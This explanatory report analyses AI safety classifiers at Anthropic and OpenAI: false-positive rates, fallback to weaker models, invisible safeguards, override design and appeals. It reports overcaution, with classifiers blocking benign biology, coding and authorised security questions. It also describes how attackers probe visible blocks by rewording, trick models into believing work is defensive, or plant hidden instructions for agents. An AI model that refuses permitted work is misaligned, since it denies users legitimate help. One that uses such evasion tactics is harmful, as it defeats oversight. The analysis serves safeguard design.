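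In the high-risk category, the same action can be a crime or ordinary professional work. Anthropic says the difference depends on who is doing it and under what authorisation. The classifier can't verify either, so Anthropic blocks these requests and accepts that this also stops professionals.

Finding vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers exploit, falls into two of the categories. Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models could not find. It wants to allow other searches, because defenders need to know what to fix and blocking prevents very little harm if an attacker could get the same result from another model. This rule is awkward to apply because a request to check code for flaws looks the same whether the flaws are easy or hard to find. A provider that uses it also has to keep updating what it blocks as other models improve.

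The categories also affect what counts as an error. Anthropic's discussion of Claude Fable 5.1, the successor it released in September 2026, defines false positives as uses "the classifier is not intended to block". A security tester working under contract has a legitimate request, but the classifier is intended to block it, so the block doesn't count as a false positive. More people therefore have a good reason to want an override than this count includes. Designers should count both groups separately because they need different remedies.

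### The complaints about Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that when its writer asked the model "What is protein?" the next day, the system switched him to a weaker model. Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the same response to basic questions about cancer. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist, said that standard cancer terminology was enough to trigger the safeguards, according to ilSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*. Claburn (2026) reported in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* that other customers said the model had refused to answer harmless questions.

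Anthropic disputed little of this. A spokesperson told Business Insider that the company had thought it needed to be "overly conservative" and block most biology-related queries. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

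These are anecdotes, and people whose questions went through had no reason to post about it. The anonymous *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* tested Fable 5 more systematically on 120 questions, each in a fresh session. The questions came from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam for language models, with 15 from each of eight subjects.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
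|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120, so the questions themselves were not the problem. One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes.

The study found that the classifier blocked 36% of benign questions, but that figure mostly reflects the choice of subjects. An exam with more philosophy would have produced a lower one. The breakdown by subject is more useful, because it shows that the blocks fell almost entirely on a few fields, so a biology student would be blocked far more often than an economics student. Anthropic's own account says that it chose to block nearly all biology, which suggests that the company expected false positives like the giraffe question. The author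 instead treats the high-school biology result as a misfire, because the classifier was presumably aimed at virology.

The computer security result also needs care, because exam questions test knowledge of terms, whereas users of a coding agent ask it to work on real programs. Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 in June because of US export controls. When it brought the model back on 1 July, it added a new classifier in response to a reported bypass, and warned that this would flag more benign requests during routine coding and debugging. A second wave of complaints followed, this time from users of coding agents. it-daily's *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5* collected reports from developers that a request to look for unused lines of code, or words such as "security", "unsafe" and "hook" in a project's files, could trigger the switch to Opus 4.8. "Unsafe" is an ordinary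 keyword in Rust, a programming language whose users were among the worst affected.

it-daily relied on Reddit posts and developers' reports, so it can't show how common these blocks were. Its account also fits poorly with a finding in the system card. 10a Labs, another of the outside testers, spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware past a very similar set of classifiers and concluded that they recognised the broader pattern of an attack as well as risky words. Both may be true. A classifier can recognise an attack from its overall pattern and still, with the threshold set low, react to a single word in an innocent file. The new classifier also came after the 10a Labs test.

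### What the published percentages count

Several percentages have circulated for how often Anthropic's classifiers step in, and they don't measure the same thing.

Anthropic reported in its launch post for Fable 5 that the safeguards triggered at least once in "less than 5% of sessions". This figure includes both correct and mistaken triggers, so it isn't a false positive rate. Anthropic published the post on the day of release and cited "early data", so the figure can't describe what the public went on to experience or the stricter classifier introduced in July.

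*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a refusal rate of 0.05% of queries. Cunningham and colleagues measured this rate on an older model six months before Fable 5 came out, and they counted single queries rather than sessions.

The difference between sessions and queries is large. If a session has 20 requests and each has a 0.25% chance of triggering the classifier, independently of the others, the share of sessions with at least one trigger is

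*1 − (1 − 0.0025)^20 ≈ 4.9%*

So a system that triggers on one request in 400 could also trigger in nearly 5% of sessions. Real triggers are not independent, because a flagged passage stays in the conversation and can set off the classifier again. Nobody outside Anthropic can convert between the per-request and per-session rates without knowing how long sessions are and how triggers cluster. The figures therefore don't show that Fable 5 blocked 100 times as often as the earlier system.

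A third figure, 0.03% of traffic, applied only to Fable 5's safeguard against using the model to develop rival frontier models. Anthropic gave this estimate in the original system card, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, and expected the affected traffic to come from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Anthropic changed the safeguard within two days and told Fortune that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

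All three are averages over everyone, so a hospital or a software company should ask for the rate in its own field.

### The biology update of August 2026

At launch, Anthropic blocked almost all biology on Fable 5 because the model could give a malicious user capabilities they couldn't find anywhere else, and because legitimate and dangerous biology can look alike. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone with a harmful purpose can hide it by presenting it as such research. Anthropic started with a very broad classifier because building a narrower one first would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months.

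Anthropic released the narrower classifier on 7 August, about two months after the launch. It had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe the harmless uses in much more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and then retrained the classifier on new data based on the revised rules.

In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks, in which a less capable model answers instead, fell by about 85%. Users should now be able to ask Fable 5 about lab results, symptoms and school biology, and clinicians can get more help with their work. Requests Anthropic considers dual use, including virology, toxicology and molecular design, still go to the weaker model, which by then was Opus 5. The company says Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top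 model* says Anthropic rewrote the safeguard rather than removing it.

Anthropic's announcement doesn't include how many harmful requests the new classifier misses, or whether that number went up. Anthropic says only that it checked that the classifier would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content. The 85% drop doesn't measure missed harmful requests, because it counts all fallbacks together. Suppose the old classifier caused 1,000 biology fallbacks in a test, and ten of those requests were harmful. The new classifier would cause 150, which could include all ten or none.

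Some details can reasonably stay private, since a description of what gets through would help an attacker. Publishing only the overall share of harmful test requests caught, before and after, would reveal much less. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reported both the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses and the refusal rate, so readers could weigh one against the other.

### A looser threshold or a better classifier

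A provider can cut false blocks by 80% in two ways, both shown in the hypothetical table. Loosening the threshold reduces false blocks from 500 to 100 but raises missed harmful requests from 5 to 20. Using a more precise classifier also reduces false blocks to 100, but missed harmful requests stay at 5. Users can't tell which change the provider made, because in both cases far fewer of them are blocked.

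Anthropic describes its biology update as mainly the second kind, in which the classifier got better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones and so could let more benign ones through. That is plausible, because the launch classifier made little attempt to separate them, which left a lot of room for easy improvement. But outsiders would need the missing figure to confirm it.

Fable 5.1 also suggests that a stricter classifier doesn't have to produce more false positives. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for it because of its greater hacking abilities, but says it produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch. This would be hard to achieve by moving a threshold alone. However, Fable 5 set a very low standard at launch, and Fable 5.1's safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5. On its help page for both Fable models, Anthropic says it is still working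 towards fewer false positives "than there are today".

To check whether retraining has improved a classifier, a provider can keep a fixed set of harmful requests and a fixed set of legitimate ones from each affected profession. It sets the new threshold so that the retrained classifier catches the same share of the harmful set as the old one did, then compares how many legitimate requests each version blocks. If the retrained classifier blocks fewer, it has improved. A drop in the total number of blocks is not enough evidence, because loosening the threshold would also cause it.

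With a more precise classifier, fewer people need an override, because it wrongly blocks 100 requests in the example instead of 500. But the people who still want one are a riskier group, since harmful requests make up 49% of the blocks, compared with 16% in the starting example. An override that lets everybody through is therefore harder to defend as the classifier gets better, and a provider that improves its classifier should reconsider how freely it grants overrides.

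Improving the classifier does little for people whose legitimate requests look the same as an attacker's. Even after more retraining, it will still block such requests from security testers and virologists unless the provider loosens the rule for everyone or identifies these users and exempts them.

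## Deciding what happens after a block

Even a precise classifier will stop some legitimate users, so the provider has to decide what they get instead of the answer they wanted. That decision also affects attackers, who can use any clear sign of a block to work out which words to change.

| Outcome | What the user learns | What an attacker learns | How much legitimate work survives |
|---|---|---|---|
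| Plain stop | That the layer blocked something, and sometimes the category | The same, on every attempt | None, unless the user starts again |
| Pause to edit the message | The same | The same, with a chance to retry at once | Whatever the user can reword |
| Visible fallback | That a weaker model answered | That the classifier reacted | Most of it, if the weaker model is good enough |
| Invisible change to the answer | Nothing | Little, unless they compare answers | Unclear, because the user may rely on a worse answer |
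| Slower extra check | That something prompted a closer look | That they are near the boundary | All of it, if the check clears the request |
| Account restriction | That recent activity looked suspicious | That the provider has noticed the account, but often not which request did it | Little, and unrelated work may suffer too |

### Stops and pauses

The easiest option to build is to stop and show the user a message. Algolia, which sells search and AI tools for websites, lets its customers write a separate message for each blocked category. It calls this message a "fallback response", although it doesn't involve a second model. The default, "I cannot process this request", doesn't tell the user what to do next, so Algolia suggests explaining what the assistant can help with.

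A block can also come too late. Algolia's output check runs only after the user's screen has displayed the whole answer. If the check finds a violation, the website's software replaces the text, but the user may already have read it. That delay is tolerable for a shop that doesn't want its assistant to discuss competitors, but it would make the check useless against dangerous instructions.

A pause keeps the conversation open and lets the user edit the message, which helps when a clumsy phrase caused the block. However, an attacker who can retry freely can also change one phrase at a time until the request gets through. Providers can make this harder by charging for blocked attempts, watching for accounts that trigger many blocks, or widening the safety margin, but each of these measures also burdens legitimate users.

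### Fallback in Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5

On Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, a file or search result can trigger a classifier just as the user's own words can. What happens after that depends on the model and the category, according to Anthropic:

| Category | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk cybersecurity, such as writing exploits or testing a network by breaking into it | May fall back to Opus 4.8 | May fall back to Opus 4.8 |
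| Dual-use biology, such as virology and toxicology | No fallback; safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.8 | Falls back to Opus 5 |
| A small set of tasks in developing frontier language models | No fallback | Falls back to Opus 5 |
| Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning | Blocked outright | Blocked outright |

The fallback model differs by category because a model that is acceptable in one field can be too capable in another. Opus 5 can take over biology requests from Opus 5.5 because Anthropic considers it less able to carry out long research projects that could lead to significant risk. Opus 5 has its own restrictions on cybersecurity requests, so those go to the older Opus 4.8. Using Opus 4.8 for both would give biologists weaker answers than necessary.

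The outright blocks are meant to prevent distillation, in which someone uses one model's output to train another. Developers can trigger a block by accident, for example by asking for a "reasoning" field in the model's output. Anthropic advises them to change the prompt, since it recommends no fallback model for this category. Ordinary questions such as "why did you do that?" are allowed.

In Anthropic's apps, a fallback works like this:

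1. Claude reruns the blocked request on the weaker model, in the same conversation.
2. The user sees a notice that the model has switched, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it.
3. The weaker model stays selected for the rest of the conversation. The user can switch back at any time, but the flagged request is still there and may trigger the same classifier again. Editing the earlier message often solves this.
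4. The weaker model has safeguards of its own and may block the request too. The user can then edit the message and retry, or apply for an exemption if the work qualifies.

For developers who build on Anthropic's programming interface, a blocked request simply stops unless they have set up fallback to a weaker model. They have to include the fallback setting in every request, and Bricken and colleagues warn that features such as retry buttons often build their own requests and leave it out. If an application runs several agents, only the agent that hit the block moves to the weaker model.

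After a fallback, the interface normally sends later requests in that conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour. This "sticky routing" saves the developer from paying for a predictable second block, but it can also send a harmless follow-up question to the weaker model when the stronger one might have answered it.

### Turning the switch off

If users turn off automatic switching in the settings, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and they can either edit the message or send it to a weaker model themselves. Some people will prefer this. When Anthropic announced in June 2026 that more Fable 5 requests would visibly fall back, one user replied, "If I wanted an answer from Opus, I'd ask OPUS", and objected to having to stop the answer, change the model back and try again, in the thread reposted as *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*.

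The setting lets users choose only whether a weaker model answers automatically when the classifier blocks a request to Opus 5.5. It doesn't let them override the block, which would mean getting an answer from Opus 5.5 itself. Security firms with an exemption can use Opus 5 with fewer cybersecurity restrictions, but Anthropic has not yet included Opus 5.5 in its cyber programme.

This makes the setting safe to offer to everyone. A malicious user who turns switching off gains no access to the stronger model's help.

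### Who pays for a block

When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic didn't charge for a request that the classifier blocked before the model had written anything. It now charges for such blocks if they concern biology, frontier model development or distillation, but still not if they concern cybersecurity. If the block comes partway through an answer, the customer pays for the input and the text written so far, whatever the category. The customer also pays separately for the weaker model's answer.

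Anthropic gives two reasons for charging. It wants to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards, and it says these three categories had the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. The first reason is sound, because an attacker who needs thousands of attempts will pay far more than a student who hits one block.

The second is harder to assess, because Anthropic gives no figures for those rates in its explanation of the charge. It also doesn't say there whether a block on a toxicologist's legitimate dual-use question counts as a false positive. The toxicologist pays for the blocked request either way, and pays again if the weaker model answers.

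Without a special rule, switching models would also add a hidden cost. Anthropic charges less for text that a model has recently processed and stored, but the weaker model has no stored copy of the conversation. At the launch prices that Bricken and colleagues describe, making a new copy cost at least 1.25 times the normal input price, and reading an existing one cost a tenth of it. Anthropic charged the lower rate after a fallback, so moving a 100,000-token conversation cost as much as 10,000 ordinary input tokens instead of at least 125,000. Anthropic still gives a credit for this on most of its models, but not after a block on Claude Haiku 5.5, its small model.

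### The reversal on invisible safeguards

Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026 with visible fallback for cybersecurity and biology, but its safeguard against helping to develop rival frontier models limited the model's help without telling the user. Users protested, and on 11 June Anthropic announced that these requests would also visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that developers would receive a reason for each fallback.

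Anthropic said it chose the invisible version to release the model quickly. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible safeguard can be aimed more narrowly, and the company said this had led to very few false positives. It called the decision "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

It also said that switching to visible safeguards and keeping them robust would mean more false positives until the classifiers improved. Visible safeguards are easier to work around because an attacker who sees every block can keep rewording the request until the notice stops appearing, so the provider needs a wider safety margin.

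The invisible version also caused problems, but they were harder to see. Developers who replied to the announcement complained that silent changes had made it impossible to compare models or test their own workflows. A researcher might conclude that a method doesn't work when the safeguard had actually weakened the answer. Users also can't report false positives they don't notice, so outsiders had no good way to check Anthropic's claim that there were very few.

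Secrecy probably wouldn't have protected the safeguard for long either, because a determined attacker could ask several models the same question and compare the answers. Ordinary users rarely do that, so they would have taken the longest to find out about it. Anthropic was right to reverse the decision, even though it meant more blocks, because users who know about a block can reword the request or use another model.

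### Rerouting and extra checks at OpenAI

OpenAI had a milder version of the same problem in early 2026. Its *Cyber Safety* page describes how classifiers sent suspicious cybersecurity requests from GPT-5.3-Codex, its coding model at the time, to the less capable GPT-5.2. At first, only a test version of OpenAI's command-line tool notified users of the switch. The company promised to add notices to its other products within days, and the request logs showed which model had answered.

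For GPT-5.6, released later that year, OpenAI added a slower check in which an automated system examines the request or answer more closely while the user waits. If the answer is safe, it appears in full; otherwise the user sees "This content can't be shown". OpenAI also let users retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model that didn't use these checks, and said that this control would never switch models without telling the user.

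For someone with a legitimate request, an extra check is often better than falling back to a weaker model, because the stronger model still answers if the check clears the request. The drawback is that the user has to wait. The provider also has to pay for the check, so it makes most sense when the first classifier is unsure.

OpenAI says its system may block, slow or reroute cybersecurity requests, even from customers with approved access for security work. It mentions a fallback model but doesn't name it. OpenAI's current models include GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra. Its general help page, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, now describes the checks without saying which models they apply to or offering a retry on a faster one, so users know less than they did in June about how a check will affect their work.

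#### Stopping an agent partway through

GPT-6 Astra has another monitor, which looks for signs that an agent handling sensitive data or making destructive changes has misread its instructions. If the monitor pauses a chat, the user can usually read the findings and allow the work to continue, as OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* explains. On mobile, and for customers whose data OpenAI doesn't retain, the chat may end without a detailed explanation or a way to resume it.

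Developers using the API can't resume a stopped conversation either. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* tells them not to retry the task automatically and to have a person review what the agent has already done. The monitor runs alongside the agent, so a harmful action may be complete before the monitor stops the agent, and stopping doesn't undo it. To prevent an irreversible action, a provider has to check it before it runs.

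### Restrictions on the whole account

A single request may reveal little about someone's intent, so OpenAI also looks at patterns over time. In June 2026, its help page warned that an account with many risky-looking cybersecurity or biology requests might face extra checks on everything it sent to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, including unrelated work. Activity in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could also slow the same person's requests in ChatGPT. The checks were temporary, but new risky activity could extend them.

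Attackers find a restriction based on their past requests harder to probe than a block on one message, because they can't easily tell which request counted against them. Legitimate security researchers, whose ordinary work triggers the restriction, have the same difficulty.

A company that builds a product on OpenAI's models can lose access because of one user. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that the company can attach an anonymous identifier to each user's requests. OpenAI may then suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation.

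The cybersecurity suspensions last seven days unless support lifts them sooner. For suspicious biology or chemistry, however, OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a complete block on the user's identifier, which OpenAI says it currently cannot undo. A permanent block is severe and the decision behind it may be wrong, so designers should include a way to reverse it.

OpenAI can also make the main model more cautious. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. Neither that announcement nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions telling these users that their accounts have stricter limits than other people's. A user who isn't told could reasonably assume that Astra refuses the same request from everyone.

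### Feedback and appeals

OpenAI's thumbs-down button, like Anthropic's, sends feedback but doesn't immediately remove the checks on an account. If clearly harmless requests keep being blocked, users can write to support with the exact message, the time, the model and a short description of the task. That is a lot of work to get one question answered, so most people will probably reword it or give up.

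Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises a response time for appeals. Anthropic warns that replies are slower than normal because of a recent launch and a rise in email. OpenAI's cybersecurity suspensions last seven days, so an appeal that takes a week would not shorten one.

The only success rates available are for banned accounts. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives these figures for January to June 2026:

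- Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts.
- It received 398,000 appeals.
- It overturned 42,000 bans on appeal.

About 11% of appeals therefore succeeded, if the overturned bans came from the same appeals. Only 0.4% of all bans were overturned, but some of the others may also have been wrong, since some people with good grounds won't have appealed. Other banned users may have had no case, because Anthropic also bans accounts for reasons such as an unsupported location. The figures don't measure how often Anthropic agrees that a single block was wrong.

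OpenAI had no comparable public table of appeals and outcomes, according to No AI Lockout, a campaign site. Providers could fix this with little effort by publishing, for each blocking category, how many complaints they received, how many they upheld and how long they typically took to answer.

Users probably have no legal right to contest a single block, even in the European Union, where two laws come close to giving them one. One of them, the Digital Services Act, requires larger online platforms to handle complaints from users whose content or accounts they restrict. But the act defines a platform as a service that spreads users' content to the public, and a private conversation with an assistant doesn't clearly fit that definition. Anthropic acknowledges in its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) that the law covers some of its services, but the enforcement it describes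 there concerns web addresses and accounts.

The EU's data protection law gives people a right to contest certain decisions that a computer makes alone, but only if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. One blocked question would rarely qualify, but losing an account that someone needs for their job is more likely to.

### When the check itself is unavailable

A classifier can crash, time out or exceed its usage limit. A fail-open system then lets content through unchecked, and a fail-closed system stops everything until the check works again.

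Algolia's guardrails fail open so that an outage doesn't disrupt the customer's assistant. The documented causes of failure include an expired access key and a misspelled model name, which both persist until someone corrects them. Algolia shows an error when the customer tests the assistant, but in live use the guardrail fails silently. A shop could therefore run without protection for months and take the lack of blocks as a sign that nothing is wrong. Any fail-open system should alert its operator when checks stop running.

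Suppose the classifier is unavailable for a random 1% of requests to the hypothetical assistant from the previous section, which receives 100 harmful requests in a million. Failing open would let through about one more harmful request per million. Failing closed would stop that request, but also about 10,000 legitimate ones, 20 times the usual 500 false positives.

For a shop's AI assistant, failing open is clearly the better choice. Failing closed makes sense if missing a single harmful request could be catastrophic, or if attackers can choose when the check fails. They might do this by flooding a classifier that has a usage limit, which would let many harmful requests through.

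An agent's actions can also do more damage than text. For agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions, OpenAI tells developers to check each action against the approved scope and to block it when review is unavailable. A developer can limit the disruption by applying this rule only to risky actions, so that the agent can still read files while it waits for review.

If the weaker fallback model is overloaded or has reached its usage limit, Anthropic's interface returns the original block and names a model the developer can try directly. This keeps harmful requests blocked but also leaves legitimate users without an answer. Anthropic therefore advises developers to reserve enough capacity on the fallback model for the number of blocks they expect.

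## Deciding which blocks a user may override

A weaker model or an appeal form doesn't help someone who needs the stronger model to finish a job now. The provider has to decide whether that person can lift the block, and the right answer differs from one block to another. Five questions settle most cases:

1. Who bears the harm if the block was right?
2. Can anyone undo that harm?
3. Does the user know something relevant that the classifier can't see?
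4. Can the provider verify it?
5. Would a malicious user take the same override?

The table applies them to an adult who asks for explicit fiction, a developer whose agent is about to delete the developer's own files, and a stranger who asks for code to break into a computer network.

| Question | Explicit fiction | Deleting own files | Attack code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm? | Mainly the reader, unless the story is about a real person | The developer, unless colleagues use the files | Whoever the user attacks |
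| Can anyone undo it? | Often there is little to undo, but emotional dependence can last | Yes, if there is a backup | Rarely |
| What does the user know? | Their age and what they want to read | Whether they still need the files | Whether the network's owner has agreed |
| Can the provider verify it? | Age, with errors | Partly, by looking for a backup and checking who made the files | Identity and employer, but hardly ever the purpose of one request |
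| Would a malicious user take it? | Children would, and so would people who want sexual material about someone real | Seldom, because they would gain little | Yes |

### Explicit fiction

An adult who wants explicit fiction seems to have a strong claim to an override, because the story needn't harm anybody else. OpenAI has failed to offer one, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an "adult mode" for ChatGPT in October 2025. The company delayed it twice and then shelved it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the mode still had no launch date in September 2026.

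Verifying age was one obstacle. OpenAI estimates age from a user's behaviour, and in internal tests it misjudged about one user in ten, The Next Web reports. If the error rate were the same for adults and children, one adult in ten would stay blocked and one child in ten would gain access. Asking for a date of birth would be even less reliable, since a child can type any year. Brazilian law has barred platforms from relying on self-declared age alone since March 2026, according to Exame's *ChatGPT ganha versão para adolescentes que restringe tópicos de conversas* (2026).

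OpenAI now uses age estimates to impose restrictions. In August 2026, it launched a stricter mode for teenagers and said it would try to enrol all young users automatically (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*). The estimate draws on more than 2,000 signals, including what hours someone uses the service, according to Exame. Experts cited in Channel 24's *ChatGPT для подростков уже запущен, но у экспертов есть серьезные сомнения* say outsiders can't judge how well this works because OpenAI hasn't published its false positive or false negative rates.

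Adult mode would have required more than switching off a classifier, because OpenAI had trained its main models to avoid sexual content. Its engineers struggled to make the models write it reliably. When they trained the models on sexual material, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out.

The override would also need a narrow scope. Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* points out that people have used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to "nudify" pictures of real people, including children. This harms the people in the pictures, so proof that the user is an adult is irrelevant. A defensible override would cover written fiction about invented adults and leave related blocks in place. OpenAI lets no one override its block on content that sexualises children. A user who asks for such content sees a warning and loses access to the account for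 24 hours, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026).

### Deleting files

A developer who wrongly confirms the deletion of their own files mostly hurts themselves, and they know better than any classifier whether the files matter. The software should still check that the files are theirs. In the earlier example of the old branches, the agent was about to delete copies on a shared server that colleagues might have needed.

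The designer can also make the harm easier to undo, which is usually better than adding another warning. If the agent moves the files to a trash folder instead of permanently deleting them, the user can reverse a mistaken approval in a few minutes, and the layer may not need to block the action.

A malicious user gains little from overriding a block on file deletion, because anyone at the keyboard could delete the files by hand. The remaining danger is text written by somebody else, such as a web page with hidden instructions for the agent. The guardrail layer must not treat that text as the user's approval.

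### Attack code

A security tester may have a contract that allows them to break into a client's network. The provider can check that the tester's firm exists, but it can hardly tell whether the contract covers a particular target. If the tester is lying, the victims are people who never consented, and the theft of their data can't be undone. Criminals would also be the most eager to use any override that required only a click.

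Even a verified tester shouldn't be able to override every block. Anthropic prohibits using Fable 5 for some techniques that defenders regularly practise, such as copying data out of a network or evading security software.

As with blocks, the stakes of an override depend on what attackers can already get elsewhere. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, would rate as severe. The same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Letting users override a block on that task would add just as little risk.

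### Mistakes, bad intent and unchecked reasons

The blocks on the file deletion and the attack code serve different purposes. The block on the deletion guards against the user's own mistake, and the user wants that protection. If the agent asks "Did you mean the shared copies too?", the developer has no reason to lie, and the answer provides information that the classifier lacked. People sometimes approve such prompts without reading them, but they aren't trying to deceive anyone.

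A block against bad intent has to work on users who want it to fail. If users have to answer "Are you authorised to test this network?", a tester and a criminal will both say yes, so the answer doesn't tell them apart.

Asking for a written reason has the same weakness. In the running example, the classifier makes 95 correct blocks and 500 false ones per million requests, so 16% of blocked requests are harmful. If the provider lifts the block for anyone who types a plausible reason, and 90% of both groups do so, then 450 legitimate requests and about 86 harmful ones go through, and the harmful share is still 16%. Requiring a reason lowers that share only if malicious users find it harder to supply one than legitimate users do. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) makes this objection to any system that infers the user's purpose from the conversation, because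 the user can invent a purpose.

In recent breaches, attackers tricked models into believing that they were doing legitimate defensive work, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*.

Main models may even refuse more often when users state a reason for their request. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined how three models from 2024 responded to 2,390 prompts from a US competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned authorisation, such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), and 11.6% of the others. Among prompts containing words like "exploit" or "payload", they refused 50.0% of those that mentioned authorisation and 28.7% of those that did not.

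Students may have mentioned their authorisation more often when the task was sensitive, which would explain part of the gap. To test this, the researchers removed the mention from refused prompts and tried again, and the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model may answer on a second try by chance, and retrying only the refused prompts can only lower the rate. The study also measured refusals by main models, so it doesn't show how a separate classifier in 2026 treats the same words. Still, it suggests that honest users can't count on an explanation to help them.

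Asking users why they want to override a block is barely a stronger barrier than a "Continue" button if the provider doesn't check their answers. The provider can still have good reasons to ask. The answers show which professions the classifier is blocking, and a false statement may matter later if the provider investigates the account.

### The expected cost of an override

The running example can also put rough numbers on the choice. All the figures remain hypothetical.

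Suppose first that the provider adds an override button that anybody can press. Of the legitimate users with a blocked request, 60% press it, and the rest reword the request or give up. Of the blocked malicious users, 95% press it, since they came for this content. The override recovers 300 legitimate tasks but lets through about 90 of the 95 harmful requests that the classifier had blocked, so the layer now stops about 5 harmful requests out of 100.

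Now suppose users must verify who they are and what work they do. Only 40% of the legitimate users pass, because many lack the documents or don't bother. Two percent of the malicious users also pass.

| | No override | Free override | Override after verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate tasks recovered | 0 | 300 | 200 |
| Blocked harmful requests that now pass | 0 | about 90 | about 2 |
| Share of all harmful requests stopped | 95% | about 5% | about 93% |
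| Share of overridden requests that are harmful | – | 23% | about 1% |

When an override takes only a click, people making harmful requests are more likely than others to use it. Harmful requests made up 16% of blocked requests but 23% of those that went through after a click.

To decide whether either override is worth having, let *M* again be the cost of letting a harmful request through and *B* the cost of blocking a legitimate one, which is also what the user gains when an override recovers the task. The override does more good than harm if

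*tasks recovered × B > harmful requests passed × M*

which is the same as

*M / B < tasks recovered / harmful requests passed*

For the free override, the break-even ratio is 300 / 90.25, or about 3. If a harmful request does more than about three times as much harm as a recovered task does good, this override makes things worse. With verification, the ratio is 200 / 1.9, or about 105.

For a provider that could offer either one, replacing verification with a free button recovers 100 more tasks but lets through about 88 more harmful requests, so the button is better only if *M / B* is below about 1.1. Between 1.1 and 105, verification is better than both the button and no override. Above 105, the provider should keep the block for everyone or find a stricter check. At the ratio of 1,000 used earlier to explain a cautious threshold, a check that passed the same 40% of legitimate users would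 be better than no override only if it passed less than about 0.2% of malicious ones.

The break-even ratio has two parts:

*break-even = (false blocks / correct blocks) × (share of legitimate users who get through / share of malicious users who get through)*

The classifier determines the first part, which is 500 / 95, or about 5.3. The check determines the second part, which is about 0.63 for the free button and 20 for verification. An age check that admitted 90% of adults and 10% of children would score 9, far better than the button but less than half as good as the verification in this example.

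The first part also shows how much harder an override is to defend when the classifier is better. With the more precise classifier from the earlier table, which makes 100 false blocks instead of 500, the break-even falls to about 0.7 for the free button and from 105 to 21 for verification. The break-even for verification also falls to 21 in the original example if 10% of malicious users pass the check instead of 2%.

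Letting users override a block without a check makes sense for the developer's files, because hardly any of the people blocked are malicious and most of the harm from a wrong approval falls on the person who gives it. Overrides for attack code need at least a good check, and for ransomware *M / B* is presumably so high that no realistic check would justify an override. Explicit fiction about consenting, invented adults belongs somewhere between the developer's files and attack code. How easy its override should be depends mainly on how much harm a provider thinks children would suffer if they were wrongly admitted.

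### What the model leaves out

The calculation treats each request as coming from a separate user, but verification normally covers a person's later requests too. One criminal who passes verification can send hundreds of requests, so there could be many more than two harmful requests per million.

The formula also uses a single average for harm. Most harmful requests probably lead to nothing, and a few could lead to a disaster that outweighs everything else in the sum. Nobody has enough data to estimate how often such disasters would happen, so a provider can't use the formula to find the right policy for the worst categories.

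Legitimate users and attackers can also turn to other models. A legitimate user who gets a decent answer from a weaker model loses only the difference between the two answers, and a block does little to hinder an attacker who can switch to a model without safeguards. *M* and *B* should therefore measure the difference the override makes, and both will shrink as freely available models improve.

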